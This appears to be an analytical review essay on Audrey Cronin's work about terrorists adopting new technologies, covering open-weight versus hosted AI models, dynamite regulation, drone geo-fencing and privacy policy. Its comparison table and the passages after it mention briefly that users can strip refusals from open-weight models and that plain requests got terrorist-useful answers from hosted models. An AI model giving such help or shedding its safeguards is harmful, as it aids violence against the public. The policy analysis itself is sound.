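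Juelich's findings should therefore count as good evidence of how far AI has spread among such groups, but as weaker evidence of how it affects the number of people those groups kill. A group may use a tool every day just because it saves time.

### Catastrophic attacks

These cases don't settle how much AI changes the threat of a rare, catastrophic attack. Broekaert and Clarke conclude that AI makes the worst scenarios much more severe and the more likely ones only moderately more severe. Byman and Subrahmanian think even a small probability of biological terrorism justifies sustained vigilance, although they expect most groups to avoid weapons that might kill their own supporters. They worry more about cults and about individuals who want mass death.

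Glazzard and colleagues reply that attention is limited and false alarms do harm. Fear of terrorists obtaining weapons of mass destruction helped justify the invasion of Iraq. In 2009 President Obama warned of terrorist cyberattacks, but no one has since confidently attributed a destructive one to a terrorist organisation.

That record is a good reason to doubt confident predictions, but it is a weaker guide to AI because one of the main obstacles to such attacks has been a shortage of expertise. The CSIS brief cites assessments in which advanced models increasingly outperform highly trained people at narrow scientific tasks. Terrorists would still need materials, facilities and practical skill, but past failures by groups without AI can't show how much it would help them.

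### Two ways of getting the same technology

Cronin's theory is more useful for the narrower question of whether it matters how terrorists get access to an AI model. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. With a hosted service, such as ChatGPT, the company keeps the model on its own computers and users send it their questions. The comparison below applies the criteria in *Power to the People* to both, though Cronin is not known to have made this comparison herself.

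| Criterion | Open-weight model on the user's own computer | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible and easy to buy | Strong fit; the developer cannot recall copies | Strong fit, but the company can close an account |
| Cheap | Free to download, though large models need expensive hardware | Free or a modest subscription |
| Simple to use | Requires some setting up | Strong fit |
| Portable | Small models run on a laptop without a connection | Works on any phone with a connection |
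| Concealable | Strong fit; the developer does not see the questions | Poor fit; the company can keep and examine records |
| Effective | Good enough for many tasks | Usually more capable, but may refuse requests |
| Many uses, including unexpected ones | Strong fit; users can alter the model and remove its refusals | Many uses, within limits the company sets |
| Part of a cluster of technologies | Strong fit | Strong fit |
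| Symbolic resonance | Weak | Weak |
| Not at the cutting edge | Strong fit | Older models fit; the newest do not |

Hosted services do best on convenience, and open-weight models do best on secrecy and control. The book doesn't rank these criteria, so they don't predict which option terrorists will prefer. In the Vienna and Delhi cases, the suspects apparently chose convenience. But hosted services leave records that investigators can find, so the known cases probably understate the use of open-weight models.

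Broekaert and Clarke quote an Islamic State supporter who recommended locally run models because they don't send questions to companies "that may report you to the feds". Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, listed 368,944 text-generation models on 26 May 2026, according to CSIS. Many are small or are variants of one another, so the total is better evidence of easy access than of danger.

Open-weight models are lower in quality than closed ones, but Fishman argues that terrorists can make do with weaker models because they tolerate imprecise targeting that an army would reject. Open-weight models also lag closed ones only briefly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recounts how, in early 2025, OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek announced comparable models, the first closed and the second open-weight. Improved closed models followed within months. Cronin has observed that terrorists adopt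 a technology in its second or third wave, but this is less reassuring when the waves are months apart.

A company that controls a hosted service can also fail to block harmful answers or to act on warnings about its users. Glazzard and colleagues cite an experiment in which plain requests produced material useful to terrorists almost as often as attempts to trick the model did. The experiment dates from 2024, and companies have since replaced the models. More recently, OpenAI's systems flagged the conversations of the person who carried out the 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but Broekaert and Clarke judge that the company failed to act on them properly.

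Hosted AI services don't fit neatly into either of Cronin's kinds of innovation. Anyone can buy access, as in a period of open innovation, but the maker keeps the product and can change or withdraw it at any time. Nobel could not do this with dynamite he had already sold. Open-weight models fit her definition of open innovation much better, but their history is closer to the Kalashnikov's than to dynamite's. A large organisation develops something that few others could afford to make, then gives it away and loses control of who uses it.

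In a commentary that Carnegie Mellon University summarises, Harry Krejsa, John Costello and Phoebe Benich, researchers at Cronin's institute, warn that poorer countries are turning to free Chinese models. They want the United States to support affordable open models of its own. The commentary is about competition with China, which Cronin had said was important but was already getting most of the attention.

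## What governments and companies should do

Cronin cites dynamite as a precedent for controlling an open technology. She has told interviewers that European police forces learned to cooperate across borders while their governments tightened controls on the explosive. Britain sent inspectors to the factories, and Nobel welcomed them. American rules stayed weak until the railway companies acted.

Nobel probably had commercial reasons for welcoming inspection, since an accident at a careless competitor's factory also damaged his product's reputation. Cronin concludes that a government can restrict a dangerous product without ruining the industry that makes it, or, as she puts it in the book, that regulation is not strangulation. The organisers of the Lionel Gelber Prize shortlisted the book and praised it for showing that governments can curb the dangers of digital technologies "without blocking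 innovation".

The history of dynamite is good evidence that an industry can survive regulation, but weaker evidence that regulation stops bombers. Britain began inspections under the Explosives Act of 1875, which Parliament passed mainly to prevent accidents. Irish republicans bombed London in the following decade, using some dynamite from the United States. This supports Cronin's wider case for international rules, because strict controls in one country achieved less while another sold dynamite freely. Anarchism also declined as the controls tightened, so it is hard to say how much they contributed to the fall in bombings.

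The show notes of Your Undivided Attention compare social media to dynamite. Both were available to almost anyone at first, and their inventors expected them to do only good. But rich and influential railway companies eventually drove the regulation of dynamite, while the largest social media companies tend to resist regulation.

Railways probably had a stronger reason to act than social media companies do, because dynamite that exploded in transit killed their workers and wrecked their track. A social media company seldom loses money over violence that its users plan or celebrate on its service. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court ruled that the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack could not hold Twitter, Google and Facebook liable for aiding it. If the railways acted because accidents were expensive, lawmakers who want technology companies to do the same may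 have to make harm expensive for them too.

Cronin gave another explanation on Big World. Governments built the roads that cars ran on, she said, but private companies built and control cyberspace, so the government gets involved much later. The railways don't fit this contrast well, because private companies owned most of the American network and still helped bring dynamite under control.

### Five policies

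In the same episode, Kay Summers invited Cronin to reorder the world with five policies of her choice. According to American University's transcript, Cronin would:

1. improve the cybersecurity of infrastructure, especially finance but also electricity, water and transport;
2. develop better measures against armed drones, such as geo-fencing around the homes of people who want it;
3. let people buy appliances that don't connect to the internet;
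4. write a bill of rights for individuals' ownership of their data;
5. build global measures to guide or regulate AI, particularly in weapons.

Educating lawmakers and the public mattered more to Cronin than any of the five proposals. She returned to the point on The Europe Desk, saying that members of Congress have no time to become experts and rely on their staff, few of whom really understand the problems of technology. Better-informed staff would cost little and help with every other proposal, but they would not settle disputes over values, such as how much privacy to give up for security.

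Infrastructure security is the easiest of the five policies to justify, because it doesn't depend on predicting who will attack. A water company with secure controls is safer from hostile states and criminals as well as from terrorists. In July 2025, Carnegie Mellon University quoted Cronin making the same case about the power supplies that companies are expanding for AI. She called the expansion "a once-in-a-generation opportunity" to replace vulnerable old systems with more defensible ones. The timing makes sense because designing security into a new system usually costs less than adding it to an old one. But new equipment often has more network connections than the equipment it replaces, and Cronin's third policy is based on the danger of needless connections. She told Summers there was "just no need" for a refrigerator to have a network connection.

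Cybersecurity also doesn't protect infrastructure from ordinary bombs. On Christmas Day 2020, a man blew up a vehicle outside a telecommunications building in Nashville and disrupted phone services across the region. In a commentary soon afterwards, Cronin urged the authorities to prepare for attacks on technology as well as attacks that exploit it. She said fear of 5G networks was a possible motive. The FBI later concluded that the man had meant to kill himself and that the bombing was not terrorism, but the building needed protection whatever his motive.

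Cronin did not tell Summers which rights her bill of rights would contain. A European Union regulation that took effect in 2018 already gave Europeans some that would fit, including rights to see and delete personal data. Cronin was concerned about ownership as well as privacy. She said the phone she had brought to the studio was useless without its software, which she did not own. Her book calls this "the new feudalism," in which companies in effect lend people their products and keep them tethered to collect data.

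The fifth policy might require states to negotiate as they do over arms control, and Cronin thought such negotiations inevitable. An agreement would bind governments, whereas her book is about people who act independently of them. It could still slow the development of weapons that later spread, as the Kalashnikov did from Soviet arsenals. But it is much harder for inspectors to establish what a weapon's software does than to count missiles, and Cronin did not say how states would check on one another.

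On The Europe Desk, she also called for more global regulation of the 3D printing files people may download, describing national rules as a patchwork. Global rules could remove files from ordinary websites and deter people who are only curious. They would have less effect on determined users, who can copy a file and share it on an encrypted platform.

### Fences for drones

According to Georgetown Security Studies Review's transcript, Cronin said that flying an armed quadcopter over a neighbour's fence was something "we should make impossible". As an example of how, she gave geo-fencing around houses, in which a drone's software uses satellite positioning to stop the drone from crossing a set boundary.

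The largest drone maker, the Chinese company DJI, has since moved in the opposite direction. It put geo-fences around airports in 2013 and added more zones in 2015 and 2016 (Engadget, *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*, 2025). DJI (2025) later announced that its American no-fly zones would become warning zones from 13 January, after similar changes in Europe the year before. Pilots now see a warning and decide for themselves whether to fly. Days before the change, a small DJI drone damaged an aircraft that was fighting the Los Angeles wildfires. Engadget cited the collision as an example of the risk of removing the geo-fences, but they were still in place when it happened.

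The American government has instead been working on legal limits on where drones can fly. In 2016 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let operators of certain sites request limits on nearby drone flights. The FAA (2026) published a proposed rule almost ten years later, on 6 May 2026. Sites in sixteen sectors, including energy, transport and chemicals, could apply, according to the FAA's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New Rule* (2026). They would have to meet the legal definition of critical infrastructure, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Process for Restricting Drone Flights Over Critical Infrastructure* (2026) explains, so an ordinary house would not qualify.

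A legal boundary lets careful pilots know where not to fly and gives the police grounds to act against careless ones. A geo-fence can also stop a drone from crossing that boundary, unless someone alters the software or builds a drone without it. Cronin's proposal would therefore be most effective against impulsive or amateur misuse and least effective against organised groups like Islamic State, which had its own workshops.

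Geo-fencing also conflicts with Cronin's wish to free people from tethered products, because it works only if the maker keeps some control over the drone after selling it. Relying on that control is risky, as DJI's update illustrates, because a company that can fence a whole fleet by changing its software can remove the fences the same way.

The United States has acted more forcefully against foreign drones. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security. This barred new sales, but the government's concern was espionage, according to ASIS International's *DJI Ban Ramifications in United States*. A home-made or American-made drone would be just as dangerous in a terrorist's hands.

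### Between catastrophe and surveillance

When Emily Traynor Mayrand asked how to manage privacy, Cronin said the question would take decades to answer and was one for Mayrand's generation. She wanted work on legal frameworks and economic incentives to begin at once, at every level from the individual consumer to the United Nations. She did not specify in that answer how much privacy to protect.

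She was similarly cautious on Big World. She expected the United States to spend the next several decades reconsidering what it means by free speech, property, and protection from search and seizure. When Summers brought up police access to locked iPhones, Cronin called the conflict between encryption and law enforcement "a very important fight" but didn't take a side. Yet much depends on the outcome, including whether anyone could enforce rules on 3D-printing files or follow recruiters once they move to encrypted services.

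Summers then asked whether the US government was "even up to this task". "It has to be," Cronin replied. "What's the alternative?" She added that the news media's business model had collapsed and that the government could not fix the media on its own. Her answer explains why the government needs to succeed but gives no reason to expect that it will, and her comments about congressional staff a few months later give some reason to doubt it.

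At the end of the episode, Summers asked whether social media is good or bad. Cronin called it inevitable, "and so therefore it's both good and bad", and said it would need good regulation. Summers took this to mean that the question no longer mattered, and Cronin agreed. But it does matter for writing the regulation, because a legislator who thinks the harm is slight should accept far less intrusion than one who thinks it is grave, even if both regard social media as permanent.

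Technology critic Tristan Harris's podcast *Your Undivided Attention* discussed the same dilemma in terms of decentralization, the transfer of power from central institutions to many separate people. According to its notes, decentralized broadcasting has led to far more independent voices but also to the loss of trusted gatekeepers, and decentralized currencies could weaken sanctions against countries such as Russia.

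The notes also describe social media as a kind of decentralized weapon. In December 2021 a viral TikTok video called for a national day of school shootings. No mass shooting took place that day, but many frightened students stayed at home, and causing fear is part of what terrorists want. Still, "weapon" is a strong word for a service that most people were using to pass on a rumour, and it is hard to reconcile with Cronin's own rule against alarmism.

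Governments may be tempted to answer such threats with over-regulation and mass surveillance. The programme describes a safe, democratic path between catastrophe and dystopia, which it pictures as the two gutters of a bowling alley. In her reply to the roundtable by Law and colleagues, Cronin similarly asked for "a middle way" between the repressive power of authoritarian states and the American habit of shrugging off dangerous individuals and small groups. She described the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as one consequence of the technological risks in her book and expected more such events if the country didn't change course.

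Few people would object to a middle way in principle, but the phrase doesn't help settle disagreements over particular powers, such as whether police may scan private messages. The show notes for the Irregular Warfare Podcast episode with Major General Roberson mention how governments "can (and sometimes cannot)" regulate dangerous technologies, but not where Cronin or Roberson thought the limits lay.

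### Companies in wartime

In April 2022, Cronin told James Lindsay of the Council on Foreign Relations on The President's Inbox that the war in Ukraine was the first truly interstate war in which technology companies were playing a key role as geopolitical actors, and that they were badly prepared for it. The companies would rather be as neutral as the Red Cross, but Russia had harassed Google and Apple employees even before the war, and had since blocked Facebook and opened a criminal case against its owner, Meta.

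Cronin saw four options for the companies, all of them poor. They could allow unrestrained free speech, which had already made them complicit in violence. They could serve their users' interests, but there were users on both sides. They could obey local laws, which would mean unsavoury compromises with governments. Or they could choose a side on principle, as Meta had partly done, which would split the internet further and help local rivals such as VKontakte in Russia.

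Cronin didn't say which she preferred. The dilemma complicates her call for regulation. Rules made by a democracy would relieve companies of some of these decisions, but a company that obeys the law wherever it operates will also obey Russian law.

Lindsay also asked about Elon Musk, whose Starlink satellites were keeping Ukrainians online. Cronin thought this support was valuable, but pointed out that Musk had just bought a large stake in Twitter and believed in unrestricted speech. She warned about relying on an owner's judgement, because people who approved of one decision might not like the next. That October Musk bought the whole company and then cut back its moderation, which supports her warning.

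### Avant's and Ormsbee's objections

In the roundtable, Deborah Avant accepted that regulation need not stifle innovation, but argued that saying so is not enough. She warned that rules aimed at terrorists could also hamper climate activists and people who build apps for containing a pandemic, and that bad rules can push well-meaning citizens into breaking the law. Cronin acknowledges in her book that policymakers lack technical proficiency, and Avant asked how regulation could work when the technology changes so quickly.

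She also thought the book trusted states too much. Her examples of officials misusing technology included political leaders spreading falsehoods on social media and targeted killings by drone. Governments can be influenced by narrow interests, so she wanted companies and civil society to share the work. The Global Network Initiative already brings companies, campaigners and academics together to limit repression and violence online.

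Cronin replied that her book was about non-state actors and that internet governance was a subject for a different book, which a colleague had already written. Many of the devices that worried her, such as quadcopters, don't depend on the web. She also hadn't assumed that states are benevolent. The book criticises China's use of digital technology and describes the US government's repression of immigrants in the Palmer Raids of 1919.

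This answers the charge that she ignores abuses by states, but not the practical objection. A study of terrorists can reasonably leave out state violence. But because she also recommends that states regulate, their record matters, and readers need to know what would limit the new powers.

In January 2026, for example, the FAA banned drones within 3,000 feet of the Department of Homeland Security's facilities and "mobile assets". The ban carried criminal penalties and applied to journalists flying drones near immigration enforcement. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026), whose lawyers challenged the ban for a photojournalist in Minneapolis, reports that the FAA withdrew it in response. A government can use the same kind of restriction to protect a power station or to avoid scrutiny. In this case, a civil society group and the threat of a court ruling checked the government,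 much as Avant would have hoped.

Matthew Ormsbee thought the book lost focus in its last three chapters and needed "actionable recommendations". He put some of the responsibility on inventors, who he thought should now foresee misuse and owed it to their users to fix software and ban abusers. Cronin is not known to have replied to him, but her interviews partly address the criticism. Particular institutions could start now on securing the electricity grid and training congressional staff. The data bill of rights and the global measures on AI are still aims, and somebody would have to decide what they require before anyone could act on them.
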